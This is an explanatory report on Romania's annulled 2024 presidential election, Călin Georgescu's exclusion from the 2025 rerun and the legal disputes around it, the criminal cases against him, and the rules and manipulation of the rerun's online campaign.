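# Romania after the annulled 2024 election: Georgescu's disqualification, the 2025 rerun and the dispute over both

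## Why was Georgescu barred from the rerun?

Călin Georgescu, born in 1962, is a Romanian far-right nationalist. In *Romania*, the Warsaw think tank OSW describes him as someone who makes pro-Russian statements and territorial claims against Ukraine and opposes European integration. On 24 November 2024 he stood for president as an independent and came first of fourteen candidates, with 2,120,401 votes, or 22.94%. Few people had expected this. A September poll had counted him among the "others", who together had 1.2%, as Andreescu notes in *Alegerile prezidențiale din 2024/2025*, a study in a Romanian human-rights review. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, who had won 19.18%, in a runoff on 8 December.

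On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes in which Romania's intelligence services and interior ministry alleged that voters had been manipulated through covert online promotion and that undeclared money had paid for the campaign. According to Andreescu, the promotion on TikTok involved 25,000 accounts and more than 130 influencers with 8 million followers between them, and peaked from 20 to 24 November. The domestic intelligence service pointed to a "state actor" without naming Russia. Moscow denies interfering, as the Bulgarian news agency BTA reported in *Romania's Central Election Bureau Rejects Calin Georgescu's Candidacy for Presidential Election* (2025).

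Two days later, with Romanians abroad already voting in the runoff, the Constitutional Court cancelled the whole election and ordered a new one from the start. The nine-judge Court oversees presidential elections, and its rulings are final. It had declined to annul the first round only four days earlier, and Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) treated the reversal as deeply worrying.

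The Constitutional Court of Romania set out its grounds in *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), or Ruling 32, and took its facts from the declassified notes. The judges held that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that circumvented electoral law and exploited the platforms' algorithms. They found that the material lacked the labels required by law on election advertising, and that the candidate's online exposure had directly reduced that of the other candidates. The same candidate had declared a campaign budget of zero lei, which the judges found inconsistent with the size of the campaign. They did not name Georgescu or find that a foreign state had backed him, although OSW later summarised the ruling as finding such backing. They said only, in general terms, that elections must be free of interference by state or non-state entities.

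### Four days in March

The annulment meant the whole election had to start again, with new electoral bureaus, candidacies and campaigning. The government set the first round of the rerun for 4 May 2025, and Georgescu filed his papers on 7 March. One of his supporters said he had about 325,000 signatures; the law requires 200,000. Polls gave him roughly 40%, according to OSW. The Polish Institute of International Affairs thought he might even have won without a runoff (*Tensions Build in Romania after Leading Candidate Blocked from Presidential Election Re-Run*, 2025).

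The file went to the Central Electoral Bureau, which registers candidates and exists only for the length of an election. Its members that spring were five High Court judges, the two heads of the Permanent Electoral Authority and seven party representatives. On 9 March, in Decision 18D, the Bureau refused to register Georgescu by 10 votes out of 14 (I.Ghe., *2025 presidential elections*, 2025). Georgescu and nine other people lodged eleven challenges, which the Constitutional Court of Romania unanimously dismissed on 11 March in *Hotărârea nr.7 din 11 martie 2025* (2025), or Ruling 7.

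Both the Bureau and the Court leaned on an earlier ruling about somebody else.

### The oath as a condition of entry

In October 2024, after the Bureau had registered Diana Șoșoacă as a candidate, two voters asked the Court to take her off the ballot. Șoșoacă is a member of the European Parliament and leads the far-right party S.O.S. Romania. The complainants cited her appearances at Russian embassy receptions, her campaign to take Romania out of NATO and the EU, and her threats against people she argued with. A majority of the judges agreed that she could not run.

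The law on presidential elections sets formal conditions for candidates, which concern paperwork and signatures, and substantive ones. The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.2 din 5 octombrie 2024* (2024), or Ruling 2, divides the substantive conditions into specific and general ones. Under the specific conditions, a candidate must be at least 35, hold Romanian citizenship, live in the country, have the right to vote, not have won the presidency twice before, and have no final prison sentence for an intentional crime. The general conditions follow from the opening title of the constitution, which declares Romania a democratic state under the rule of law.

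The presidential oath ties these general values to an individual candidate. The constitution prescribes the oath's wording, which includes promises to respect the constitution and defend democracy. The judges reasoned that it would be inadmissible for someone who failed these conditions from the outset to run, win, and then swear the oath as a mere formality, and that its content therefore binds candidates from the day they file.

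Two other points from Ruling 2 came up again in Georgescu's case. The judges said they could assess a candidate's conduct without waiting for another court to rule. They also said only the Constitutional Court could examine these conditions.

Judge Laura-Iuliana Scântei dissented. In her view, the Court's job was to check objective facts, such as deadlines, signatures and prohibitions already written into law, and her colleagues had in effect legislated two new conditions that depend on a person's opinions and behaviour. She also objected that they had done so without the safeguards of a fair trial. When the Court considers banning a political party, the law requires it to summon the party and hear evidence, but a candidate got neither safeguard. Five months later, Scântei joined the unanimous vote that confirmed Georgescu's exclusion. She wrote no separate opinion, so it is unclear whether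 she now regarded Ruling 2 as settled law.

### From a spoiled election to an unfit candidate

Ruling 2 gave the Bureau a test but no information about whether Georgescu had failed it. For that the Bureau turned to Ruling 32.

In Decision 18D, the Bureau argued that democracy rests on fair elections that follow the law. It said Georgescu had disregarded electoral procedure and had thereby broken the duty to defend democracy that Ruling 2 imposes on candidates. It also argued that, by annulling the 2024 election on account of his conduct, the Court had "implicitly" settled that he did not qualify, so nobody could treat him as eligible when the election started again. On this reasoning, it no longer mattered whether his signatures and declarations were in order. The Bureau also worried that if it registered Georgescu and nobody objected in time, the Court might end up annulling a second election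 after the votes were in.

Neither Ruling 2, which concerned Șoșoacă, nor Ruling 32, which annulled the election, explicitly bars Georgescu. The Constitutional Court of Romania said in Ruling 7 that the annulment concerned the regularity of the process, "not the exclusion of a candidacy". The judges therefore did not adopt the Bureau's claim that they had already implicitly decided the matter. They upheld his disqualification on the narrower ground that the Bureau had taken general principles from Ruling 2 and applied them to Georgescu by its own reasoning.

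Marian Enache, the Court's president, defended that reasoning three days later in the Constitutional Court of Romania's *Comunicatul Președintelui Curții Constituționale a României* (2025). He argued that because the constitution obliges everyone to obey the law, Georgescu had broken the constitution by breaking electoral law. Taken literally, this makes every offence a breach of the constitution. One of the challengers, Mihai Rapcea, had already warned the judges that by this logic an administrative fine could bar somebody from standing. Enache meant much graver breaches, ones that distorted a national vote, but neither he nor the Court said how serious a breach must be to disqualify a candidate.

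The Bureau's case against Georgescu was that he had cheated. None of his speeches or policies appears in its reasoning, as the Court reproduced it. Șoșoacă, by contrast, lost her place because of what she had said and campaigned for.

### What may the Bureau check?

Most of the challengers objected that respect for democracy is not among the conditions for candidates in Law 370/2004, the statute on presidential elections. The law requires the Bureau to verify those conditions, register the candidates who meet them and reject the rest. Elena Radu, one of the ten, added that the constitution lets the state restrict a fundamental right only by law, which the Court's own case law defines as an act of parliament. Radu argued that an administrative body could therefore hardly create a new restriction by interpreting a court ruling, and also found it odd to punish Georgescu for breaking an oath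 he had never taken.

Georgescu argued that the Bureau had no authority to make this assessment, because the Constitutional Court's own Ruling 2 had reserved it for the Court.

The judges conceded that, under the statute, the Bureau checks only the formal and specific conditions. But Ruling 32 had called for new candidacies, for the new Bureau to evaluate them, and for a fair and transparent new campaign, "by reference to constitutional principles and values". The Court explained that this wording had empowered the Bureau to apply the constitution directly, for this one election and because of the exceptional circumstances.

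This is a lot to infer from half a sentence. In the Romanian text, the phrase comes at the end of a list whose last item is the campaign, and a reader in December 2024 could easily have taken it to apply only to the campaign. If the judges meant to hand over a power that they had declared exclusively theirs two months earlier, they did not say so clearly.

The argument also depends on 2024 and 2025 being, in some sense, the same election. Georgescu said they were separate elections, each with its own government decisions and calendar, and that the annulment had voided everything in the first, including the candidacies. He added that the authorities had accepted his file in 2024 and that neither the file nor the legal criteria had changed since. The Court agreed that the rerun was a new process, but held that it was sufficiently connected to the 2024 election because it originated in Ruling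 32 and served to fill the same five-year term, the one following the mandate won in 2019.

### No conviction

No criminal court had convicted Georgescu. Prosecutors had charged him in February 2025, but the statute disqualifies only people with a final prison sentence. The challengers argued that breaches of campaign-finance rules carry administrative penalties at most. Georgescu maintained that the Constitutional Court was not a court of law in the relevant sense, and could hold against him only facts that a competent court had established after a fair trial. He also argued that he should not be held responsible for the acts of third parties, whether a foreign power or NGOs.

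Ruling 7 does not address the missing conviction. Ruling 2 comes closest to an answer, claiming that the judges may examine breaches of the constitution themselves. That position is coherent if exclusion is a safeguard and not a punishment, and Enache did describe constitutional justice as mainly preventive. It is harder to defend given where the facts came from. Cătălin Georgescu, another of the challengers, objected that Ruling 32 had relied on material from the intelligence services that nobody could contest in the proceedings. The Bureau then relied on that ruling, and the Court relied on the Bureau's decision. Călin Georgescu never had a hearing at which he could dispute the evidence.

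Georgescu complained about this too, citing January recommendations from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The judges replied that registration is an administrative step, not a dispute between parties, and that their own review is abstract and done on paper. They added that they had posted the challenges on the Court's website so that anyone interested could send written submissions, which Georgescu did.

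Several of those who challenged the Bureau's decision had warned that its reasoning would bar Georgescu from running for president for life, a harsher result than the law imposes on convicted criminals, who can regain the right to stand through rehabilitation. The Court answered that a breach of constitutional values does not lead to a perpetual sanction, and that future bodies would judge each case on its merits, taking the electoral cycle into account. It did not say when or under what conditions he could stand again.

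### Militant democracy and its critics

The quarrel over competence reflects an older dispute about whether a democracy may exclude people who would use its procedures to subvert it. Constitutional lawyers call the view that it may "militant democracy". Radu Cornea defended this view in *Romanian Militant Democracy in Action* (2025), published on Verfassungsblog three weeks after Ruling 7.

Cornea argues that Romania's constitution is combative because it came out of the 1989 revolution, which overthrew a dictatorship. It declares anti-democratic parties unconstitutional and puts certain principles beyond amendment. In Cornea's view, the presidency needs special protection because a president can command the armed forces, appoint three of the nine Constitutional Court judges, call referendums and, in some circumstances, dissolve parliament. Cornea also recalls the 1946 election, when massive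 fraud helped Soviet-backed communists take power. Given that precedent, Cornea argues, letting a compromised election run its course would have damaged the constitutional order itself.

Yet Cornea also criticises Ruling 2, calling its reasoning "fairly byzantine". The constitution has a provision against anti-democratic parties but no equally visible one against candidates, and he doubts that anyone could have foreseen the oath becoming a test for candidacy. A pliant court could one day use criteria as broad as "defending democracy" to keep a democratic opposition off the ballot.

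In his view, these flaws don't affect the annulment, because it rests on the Court's separate duty to ensure that presidential elections are free and fair. That seems right, but the argument gives much less support to Georgescu's exclusion, because the Bureau needed the oath test as its starting point. Without Ruling 2, Decision 18D has a finding about a bad election but no rule that disqualifies anyone.

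Andreescu objects to the rule itself, arguing that no legal principle gives a candidate for an office the duties of the person who holds it. The president must see that the constitution is respected, but a candidate has no means of doing so. Members of parliament swear an almost identical oath, yet nobody screens them for it beforehand. He also worries about who would do the screening. Each chamber of parliament appoints three of the nine constitutional judges, as does the president, so he reckons that at least six reflect the governing majority of the day. He also thinks the test is applied arbitrarily, since the authorities let George Simion run despite statements that Andreescu considers much like Șoșoacă's.

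Andreescu is even blunter about Ruling 7, calling the empowerment of the Bureau "a trick". The Court listed earlier decisions in which, it said, it had told public bodies to apply the constitution directly. Andreescu examined one from December 2015 that he considers typical and found that the judges had only reminded parliament of an existing duty, without giving any body a new power. He argues that only the legislature could give the Bureau such a power.

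Andreescu criticises the judges even though he wanted Georgescu barred. He regards Georgescu as a danger to Romanian democracy who had seriously violated electoral law and had no legitimate claim to continue in the same contest. He argues that the judges should have said so in December by naming Georgescu in Ruling 32 and expressly excluding him. Failing that, he thinks they could have excluded him themselves on 11 March, when the case was before them.

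This would have been a cleaner route and would have answered the objection about the Bureau's powers. It would not have answered Scântei's complaint from October, that a court which judges a person's conduct owes that person a proper hearing, or provided the act of parliament that Radu demanded. The Court had no written rule disqualifying a candidate for what Georgescu had allegedly done, and no procedure for establishing that he had done it. This is probably a more serious problem than the Bureau's powers, which took up most of the argument in March.

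### The protests, and Șoșoacă again

Georgescu's supporters were waiting outside the Bureau when news that it had rejected his candidacy came on the evening of 9 March. Some forced the gendarmes' fences (Lupășteanu, 2025, *PresidentialElection2025/Central Electoral Bureau rejects registration of Calin Georgescu's candidacy (official)*). Riot police moved in, and the trouble spread to Bucharest's Old Town, where demonstrators threw stones and firecrackers (Dumitrescu, *Romanian electoral bureau invalidates Calin Georgescu's presidential candidacy*). Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the violence.

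OSW observed that neither the Bureau's refusal nor the Court's ruling brought large-scale protests, even though Georgescu was polling at about 40%. Simion and Anamaria Gavrilă, who leads another radical-right party, called the exclusion a coup d'état, but both entered the race and neither declared the rerun illegitimate.

The Bureau had registered Șoșoacă in 2024, but on 15 March, the last day for filing, it refused her in the same session in which it accepted Simion, Antonescu (2025) reported in *Central Electoral Bureau*. It again cited Ruling 2, which was about Șoșoacă herself. I.Ghe. reported that the Constitutional Court confirmed the refusal.

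## What is Georgescu on trial for?

On 26 February 2025, nine days before he filed his papers for the rerun, police stopped Georgescu in Bucharest traffic and took him to the General Prosecutor's Office for questioning. Prosecutors were carrying out 47 searches at the time, some of them targeting a group led by Horațiu Potra. *Romania prosecutors launch criminal case against former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu* (JURIST, 2025) described Potra as a former mercenary and Georgescu's security chief. By early December 2026, three cases against Georgescu had reached the courts, and none had produced a verdict.

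### The charges of February 2025

Prosecutors suspected Georgescu of six offences. The most serious was attempted incitement to acts against the constitutional order, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu officially indicted after quoting fascist leader*. The others were spreading false information, making false statements about his campaign funding and his assets, promoting war criminals and fascist ideas, and founding or supporting fascist and antisemitic organisations. Prosecutors placed him under judicial control for an initial 60 days, which left him free but under restrictions.

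Only the charge of false statements concerned the funding of the 2024 campaign, for which Georgescu had declared a budget of zero. Neither of the indictments that followed in 2025 includes this charge. The indictment on the constitutional order ends with a list of matters that prosecutors dropped or passed to other offices, but the campaign declarations are not on it. Prosecutors may still be pursuing the false statements charge in another file, or they may have dropped it. Both indictments also omit the charges about fascist and antisemitic organisations.

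Campaign money is only background in the constitutional-order case. In the indictment, *Rechizitoriu PARTEA 3*, prosecutors Marius Iacob and Gheorghe Cornescu (2025) allege that Georgescu had Potra ask the businessman Frank Timiș for 20 to 35 million dollars. The contacts began by April 2022 and included talks about reopening Romania's mines, especially its gold mines. The prosecutors describe a request, not a payment. They also allege that Potra provided Georgescu with free use of a Mercedes that cost about 16,900 lei a month to rent. Both claims might be relevant to Georgescu's declared campaign budget of zero, but the prosecutors use them to show how close he and Potra were.

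### The riding centre and the seven cars

The General Prosecutor's Office alleges that on 7 December 2024, the morning after the annulment, Georgescu secretly met Potra at a riding centre in Ciolpani, north of Bucharest, from 10:51 to 12:01 (Parchetul de pe lângă Înalta Curte de Casaţie şi Justiţie, *22 persoane trimise în judecată în dosarul vizând comiterea unor acțiuni*, 2025). They allegedly discussed a plan for 8 December, the day of the cancelled runoff. Under this alleged plan, Potra and others with military training would join protests in the capital and turn them violent, expecting the mood to spread through the crowd. Prosecutors say the aim was to change the constitutional order, or at least to keep the state from exercising its powers.

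Georgescu then allegedly contacted the leader of Frăția Ortodoxă, a radical nationalist organisation, and told him he would give his supporters a concrete call to action the next day. That evening he appeared on the television channel Realitatea Plus, where, according to the prosecutors, he spread alarming falsehoods and urged people to keep voting despite the annulment.

At about 9:30 the same evening, Potra gathered his group in a café in Mediaș, a town in Transylvania. He and 20 other men set off for Bucharest in seven cars. Somebody called the emergency number, and police stopped all seven between 1:30 and 3:00 in the morning. In four of them they found knives, daggers, telescopic batons, pepper spray, knuckledusters, axes, two pistols and 65 fireworks of the most powerful class that professionals may use.

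Romanian law treats preparation for this offence as an attempt, so prosecutors don't need to show that the group attacked anyone, and they do not allege that it did. They must prove that the men were preparing violence to change the constitutional order or obstruct the state. The weapons alone don't prove this. One of the pistols fired rubber bullets, and its owner was entitled to have it, as Iacob and Cornescu acknowledge. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for taking axes and 65 professional fireworks to a protest.

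Prosecutors say they found a store of weapons and ammunition, some of prohibited types, and large amounts of cash and gold when they searched Potra's properties. In another case, prosecutors froze the equivalent of 24.2 million lei and 28.91 kilograms of gold. Potra faces separate charges over weapons, explosives and fireworks, and one of public incitement. The prosecutors also asked their colleagues in Sibiu to handle suspected tax evasion over security work and training in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

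### Instigator or accomplice?

Prosecutors first treated Georgescu as the instigator of the plan. On 4 August 2025 they reclassified him as an accomplice, as Dumitrescu reported in *Prosecutors reclassify Călin Georgescu as accomplice in case of attempted coup*. The indictment of 16 September accuses him of complicity in attempted acts against the constitutional order and of spreading false information on two occasions, including the broadcast of 7 December. It names Potra and the 20 others as the perpetrators.

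Georgescu is accused mainly of what Romanian lawyers call "moral" complicity, meaning that he strengthened Potra's resolve to commit the offence. Iacob and Cornescu say that Georgescu arranged the venue in Ciolpani and insisted on secrecy, and that a witness had the impression he was leading the conversation. They also cite a WhatsApp exchange in which a group member asked Potra whether they should take to the streets, and Potra answered that he was waiting to see what "CG" would say.

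That message is good evidence that Potra took his cue from Georgescu's public statements, but much weaker evidence that Georgescu knew what Potra meant to do. Prosecutors infer that he knew because the two men had worked together for years, Potra had publicly called for subversive action, and Georgescu knew of Potra's reputation as a mercenary. All of this could be true even if Georgescu met Potra that morning and agreed to nothing violent.

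The prosecutors' account of Georgescu's role is also hard to reconcile with the September charge that he was an accomplice. They argue that his influence shifted decision-making from Potra to himself, and they call his part "essential". This sounds more like their February allegation that he was an instigator.

### From the indictment to the first witnesses

Potra left Romania before the police searched his house in February 2025. Two days after the searches, prosecutors asked the High Court for the preventive arrest of 18 men, meaning custody before any verdict, and for warrants in absentia against Potra, his son and another relative (Lupășteanu, 2025, *Prosecutors request preventive arrest of 18 defendants in Georgescu case*). The court granted them. By September the 18 were out of custody and under judicial control. Georgescu was under no restriction in this case.

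Potra was later held in pre-trial detention. The High Court moved him to house arrest with an electronic bracelet in mid-June 2026 and released him under judicial supervision on 3 September, as Marica (2026) reported in *Romanian court lifts house arrest for mercenary Horațiu Potra*.

Before a Romanian criminal trial can begin, a judge checks the legality of the indictment and evidence in a stage called the preliminary chamber. In Georgescu's case, this took almost a year. On 9 March 2026 the judge at the Bucharest Court of Appeal threw out 17 witness statements because investigators had violated the right to silence. Ernst, in *Bucharest Court invalidates witness testimonies in coup attempt case against Călin Georgescu*, reported that the court gave prosecutors five days to say whether they still wanted a trial or would take the file back. On 2 April the Court of Appeal allowed the case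 to proceed. Prosecutors and defendants both appealed. The High Court rejected all the appeals on 6 August, according to Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*.

The first hearing was on 9 September and the second on 28 September. On 27 October the judges adjourned so that the defendants could state their position and the parties could discuss what evidence to hear. They adjourned again on 11 November.

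The first witnesses appeared on 2 December. The owner of the riding centre denied training mercenaries or criminals and testified that he used the place to prepare horses for films (Mediafax, *Călin Georgescu, la Curtea de Apel București*, 2026). A witness with a protected identity spoke about military activities in Congo (Stan, *Depoziție-surpriză în procesul Călin Georgescu*, 2026). Evidence about Congo may help show what Potra's men were capable of, but it has little bearing on what Georgescu agreed to in Ciolpani, on which the case against him depends.

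### Promoting the Legionary movement

In July 2025 prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial before the court of Bucharest's Sector 1 on charges of promoting the Legionary movement's ideas in public and promoting the cult of people guilty of war crimes. Both are crimes under a 2002 emergency ordinance. The Legionary movement, also known as the Iron Guard, was Romania's fascist movement from the 1920s to the 1940s.

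In a statement that Secunda TV published in full, prosecutors accuse Georgescu of five acts between June 2020 and May 2025. They say he praised Corneliu Zelea Codreanu, founder of the Legionary Movement, and Ion Antonescu, Romania's wartime dictator and a convicted war criminal. The most concrete accusation concerns a protest against pandemic restrictions in Bucharest on 2 October 2021, where Georgescu allegedly gave the Legionary salute and delivered a speech that copied Antonescu's words, gestures and tone of voice almost exactly.

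The latest of the five acts dates from 16 May 2025, two days before the rerun's runoff. Later that month prosecutors summoned Georgescu and told him they had widened the investigation because he had publicly quoted Codreanu.

Other parts of the accusation are more abstract. The prosecutors list the rebirth of the nation through a "new man", the need for a predestined leader, the glorification of the past and a populist ultranationalism with a mythical Christian core. This list closely follows the definition of fascism by the British historian Roger Griffin, who treats the myth of national rebirth as central to it. The definition is respectable scholarship but too broad for a criminal court, because plenty of nationalists glorify the past and call for a strong leader without promoting the Legionary movement. The 2021 speech and the praise for named Legionaries will therefore probably matter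 more to the outcome than this list.

Georgescu denies being a fascist or an extremist. The trial was still under way on 3 November 2026, when officers brought him from custody to the Sector 1 court (Ciobanu, 2026, *Călin Georgescu, în boxa acuzaților în procesul de propagandă legionară*).

### The fraud case

On 21 September 2026 police again stopped Georgescu in traffic, this time in a third case, as Ionescu and Hera (2026) reported in *În ce dosare penale mai este vizat Călin Georgescu*. He has been in preventive arrest in that case since 29 September, together with the businessman Ionel Rusen. DIICOT, the prosecution office for organised crime and terrorism, indicted both men for fraud on 12 November.

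DIICOT alleges that they persuaded a Romanian businessman to pay €1.1 million for a supposed bank guarantee. Veridica's *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune* reports that the guarantee was meant to secure a loan, which never materialised. Prosecutors have opened a separate file on an Italian citizen, Massimiliano Arena, whom they consider part of the same scheme.

According to DIICOT, the money in this case has nothing to do with the campaign, so a verdict either way would not show whether the annulment was right. Georgescu has arrived under escort at hearings in the separate constitutional-order case, so people abroad could easily think he was in custody for the alleged coup. On 11 November Potra told reporters at the court that Georgescu would "of course" get out of preventive arrest (Buciu, 2026, *Horațiu Potra a ajuns la Curtea de Apel București*), but Georgescu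 was still in custody three weeks later.

### Are the prosecutions political?

Georgescu presents himself as the target of a regime. After prosecutors widened the Legionary case, he declared that America and President Trump would soon help to bring down "the neocolonial regimes", Romania Insider reported. His supporters can point to the timing. Police first picked him up when he was leading the polls and about to file for the rerun. Three of the five acts in the Legionary case date from 2020 and 2021, but prosecutors opened proceedings only in 2025, after he had come first in a presidential election. Even Secunda TV, which is critical of Georgescu, complained that investigators had left him alone for years.

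The delay suggests that his success made the prosecutors act, but it doesn't show that the accusations are false. It is weaker evidence of the prosecutors' motives in the constitutional-order case, where the police found the weapons within two days of the annulment.

Alex Florența, the prosecutor general, answered on 16 September 2025 that the constitutional-order case was the most serious that prosecutors had monitored in 35 years, as Marica reported in *Case involving ex-presidential candidate Călin Georgescu is “most serious in 35 years”*. The gravity of the case explains why prosecutors would pursue it but gives no reason to trust their motives. Secunda TV claimed that Florența had held that day's press conference to please President Nicușor Dan. The newspaper Bursa, in *Who protected Georgescu and Potra?*, instead suspected that somebody inside the state was shielding Georgescu, because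 he faced the milder charge and was still free.

The judges' rulings are better evidence than either suspicion. The judges have thrown out 17 of the prosecution's witness statements, rejected its appeal and released its main defendant from detention, but they have also refused to stop the trial. The prosecutors may still have a political motive, but courts that simply did what prosecutors wanted would not have ruled this way.

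### Russia and the vote

In September 2025, Florența said publicly that Georgescu had benefited from hybrid warfare coordinated by Moscow (Marica, *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial for complicity*). A week later he said that Potra was Georgescu's link to Moscow. By his account, the two men had been in contact since autumn 2021, and Potra had travelled to Moscow in autumn 2023 and again in September 2024, two months before the vote (Romania Insider, *Romania’s general prosecutor points to early connections between Russia and Horațiu Potra*, 2025). Florența also said there was firm information that Potra was seeking asylum in Russia.

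The indictment of Georgescu, Potra and the others does not charge them with working for a foreign state or manipulating the election. The plan it describes began the day after the annulment, so it cannot have been one of the Constitutional Court's reasons. The prosecutors argue that violence against the authorities would be unjustified even if people believed the contested decision was wrong or abusive. On that reasoning, the judges can convict or acquit without deciding whether the annulment was sound.

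The Legionary case is about Georgescu's speeches and the fraud case is about a private payment, so neither requires a court to rule on foreign interference. Prosecutors have a separate file on the annulment itself. A criminal court could rule on how the 2024 campaign worked and who paid for it only if prosecutors brought charges from that file.

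## What rules governed the online campaign, and who won the rerun?

On 16 January 2025, the government adopted Emergency Ordinance 1/2025 without waiting for a court to establish how the 2024 campaign had worked. The ordinance's rules on online campaigning applied only to the rerun. According to SpotMedia (2025), Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu said that social media had "favored a certain competitor" in 2024 and that the new fines could cost some corporations billions of euros.

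Vot Corect (2025), a coalition of Romanian election observers, complained that the government had adopted the changes without transparency. The OSCE's election-observation office, ODIHR, made a similar criticism in *Romania Repeat Presidential Election 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025). Under Council of Europe guidance, states should not change the fundamental rules of an election in the year before the vote. Romania had changed some of its election rules less than four months before the rerun.

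### What needed a label

*Informare acte normative adoptate cu incidență în materia drepturilor cetățenilor* (2025), a bulletin from Romania's ombudsman (Avocatul Poporului), reproduces the ordinance, which defines political advertising as any written, online, audio or video material used in the campaign that directly or indirectly urges voters to choose or reject a clearly identified candidate. The government took most of the ordinance's other definitions from the EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which covers messages that someone normally pays for, produces in-house or runs as part of an advertising campaign. The Romanian definition leaves out this condition, so an unpaid post could count.

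Only "political actors" had to label their material. This EU term covers parties, candidates, elected officials, party leaders, members of public administrations and campaign organisations. It also covers anyone who represents or acts on behalf of one of these and promotes its political aims. Most of the later problems came from this last category.

Labels on online political advertising had to identify it as such, name the sponsor, disclose any targeting and declare that the money came from lawful sources. *Ghidul privind etichetarea materialelor publicitare politice/materialelor de propagandă electorală* (2025), a labelling guide from April, prescribed a white band across the top 10% of the image, with an eight-digit code for the campaign's financial agent. A political actor who left out the label risked a fine of 15,000 to 50,000 lei (about €3,000 to €10,000). Posts made before the campaign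 opened on 4 April needed no label unless someone reposted them.

### From a complaint to a removal

Anyone who found a non-compliant advertisement could complain, according to the telecoms regulator ANCOM. Complainants used a form, *Plângere* (2025), to identify the platform, the exact web address and whoever had published the content. Complaints about very large platforms such as TikTok and Facebook went to the Central Electoral Bureau, which had to rule the same day.

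If the Bureau upheld a complaint, its decision counted as an order against illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The Permanent Electoral Authority, which administers elections, passed the order to the platform. The platform had five hours to remove the material or face a fine of 1% to 5% of its turnover. Anyone who objected had 48 hours to go to the Bucharest Court of Appeal.

The Bureau applied the rules to a party, the Save Romania Union (USR), after it switched its support on 9 April from its own candidate, Elena Lasconi, to Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest. Three days later the Bureau ruled that the USR could not campaign for Dan while Lasconi was on the ballot. The party was a political actor, and its messages backing Dan urged people to vote for an identified candidate. Labelling the messages would not have made them permissible, because the guide allowed parties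 to advertise only for candidates they had formally nominated. The USR replied that its leadership had decided whom to support under the party's statutes, and said it would challenge the ruling in court (Aradon's *Decizia BEC este un abuz grav și o vom contesta în instanță*). On 23 April the Bureau clarified that a party in this position could still express support in messages to its own members and supporters. By then some USR supporters had stopped campaigning, while others kept handing out leaflets.

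Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, challenged one of the Bureau's removal orders in court. The Court of Appeal dismissed the complaint, but Meta appealed on 13 May and the High Court ruled in Meta's favour on the substance. The Bureau rarely lost in court. ODIHR counted 89 challenges to its decisions at the Court of Appeal, most of them about online content, and all were rejected. Thirty-three went on to the High Court, which fully upheld two appeals and partly upheld one.

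The human-rights group APADOR-CH had objected to this procedure in January, in *The Government introduces the political control of online communication* (2025). Under the ordinary election law, an appeal suspends a bureau's decision, but under the ordinance the platform had to act before any court reviewed the case. The group also considered the Bureau a political body, since by its count 13 of the 18 members were party representatives or owed their posts to politicians. It wanted platforms to remove content only after a final judgment, which courts would have to deliver within days.

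Having a court hear each case first would have protected lawful posts better, but it's hard to see how a court could have handled so many complaints. The Bureau had ordered the removal of 629 posts by 14 April, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). By the end it had issued more than 6,000 decisions, which produced over 10,500 requests for removal. It published 3,022 of these decisions in the last four days of the runoff campaign, or about 755 a day, and ODIHR found errors and inconsistent assessments among them. With only 17 people, the Bureau could hardly have examined that many cases properly either.

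### Who is a political actor?

The Bureau mostly acted against missing labels, so its power over an ordinary user's post depended on whether that user was a political actor. Under the EU definition, a person is a political actor only if they represent or act on behalf of a party, candidate or similar body, so someone who just writes about a candidate they like is not one.

The Bureau often read the term more broadly. People with no public affiliation to a party or candidate told ODIHR's observers that the Bureau had ordered the removal of their posts supporting or criticising candidates. Many others stopped posting about politics because they feared a fine. An opinion piece in G4Media called the Bureau "Orwellian" and argued that the text of the EU regulation it cited did not support its decisions.

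The labelling guide may have encouraged the broad reading by stating that a party member is "unequivocally" a political actor, although the regulation does not mention ordinary members. In 15 cases, people challenging the Bureau asked the Court of Appeal to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. The judges refused every time, and the High Court refused a similar request from Meta while ruling in the company's favour.

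The Bureau also flagged accounts as inauthentic, meaning fake or hiding who ran them. ODIHR objected that neither the ordinance nor any other rule gave the Bureau clear criteria for identifying such accounts.

Campaigners could also lawfully avoid the labelling rules by posting when they did not apply. The rules lapsed between the first round on 4 May and the start of the runoff campaign on 9 May. In those days Simion posted 53 times and Dan 40 times, and both campaigns spread material without labels. According to figures from the Romanian group Expert Forum, cited by ODIHR, parties had also spent about 68 million lei between January and March, before the official campaign, nearly three quarters of it on media and campaign contracts.

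### Fake accounts and generated images

ODIHR followed more than 60 social media accounts, including those of all the candidates. It found widespread attempts to manipulate the visibility of most of them, using bots, troll farms and AI-generated content that influencers and partisan news pages then spread. Simion posted less than Dan in the runoff campaign, 179 times against 305, but his most popular video each day averaged 2.13 million views against Dan's 1.03 million. Dan won the runoff, so these view counts were a poor guide to the vote.

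TikTok announced on 16 May that it had removed some 25,000 fake accounts during the campaign, along with two covert networks, totalling about 90 accounts, that it traced to Romania. On 29 May, after the vote, Meta reported removing a network of 660 accounts that had spent about $177,000 on advertising. ODIHR, citing the firm Refute, reported that 48% of TikTok comments during the campaign came from outside Romania, although only 24% of adult citizens live abroad. The difference could be due to foreign manipulation or to emigrants commenting more than people at home.

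Networks of pages that attacked several candidates posted AI-generated material. EDMO reported that Dan was the main target of manipulated or generated content, and that the same pages also attacked Simion and Crin Antonescu, the governing coalition's candidate. Luca (2025), writing for the defence ministry's site on disinformation, described pages that normally post AI-generated pictures and messages but can switch to political manipulation at certain times. ODIHR lists AI content alongside bots and troll farms but does not estimate how much there was, so it is impossible to say whether it mattered more than older methods.

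Much of the deception needed little technology. Before the runoff, TikTok users spread false reports that leaders of the traditional parties were being arrested or fleeing the country. InfoRadar (2025) reported that the interior ministry had more than 160 accounts taken down for impersonating the police or other parts of the ministry. AUR added to the confusion by spreading rumours of possible fraud, according to a report by Romanian observers published by EPDE (2025), a European network of election monitors.

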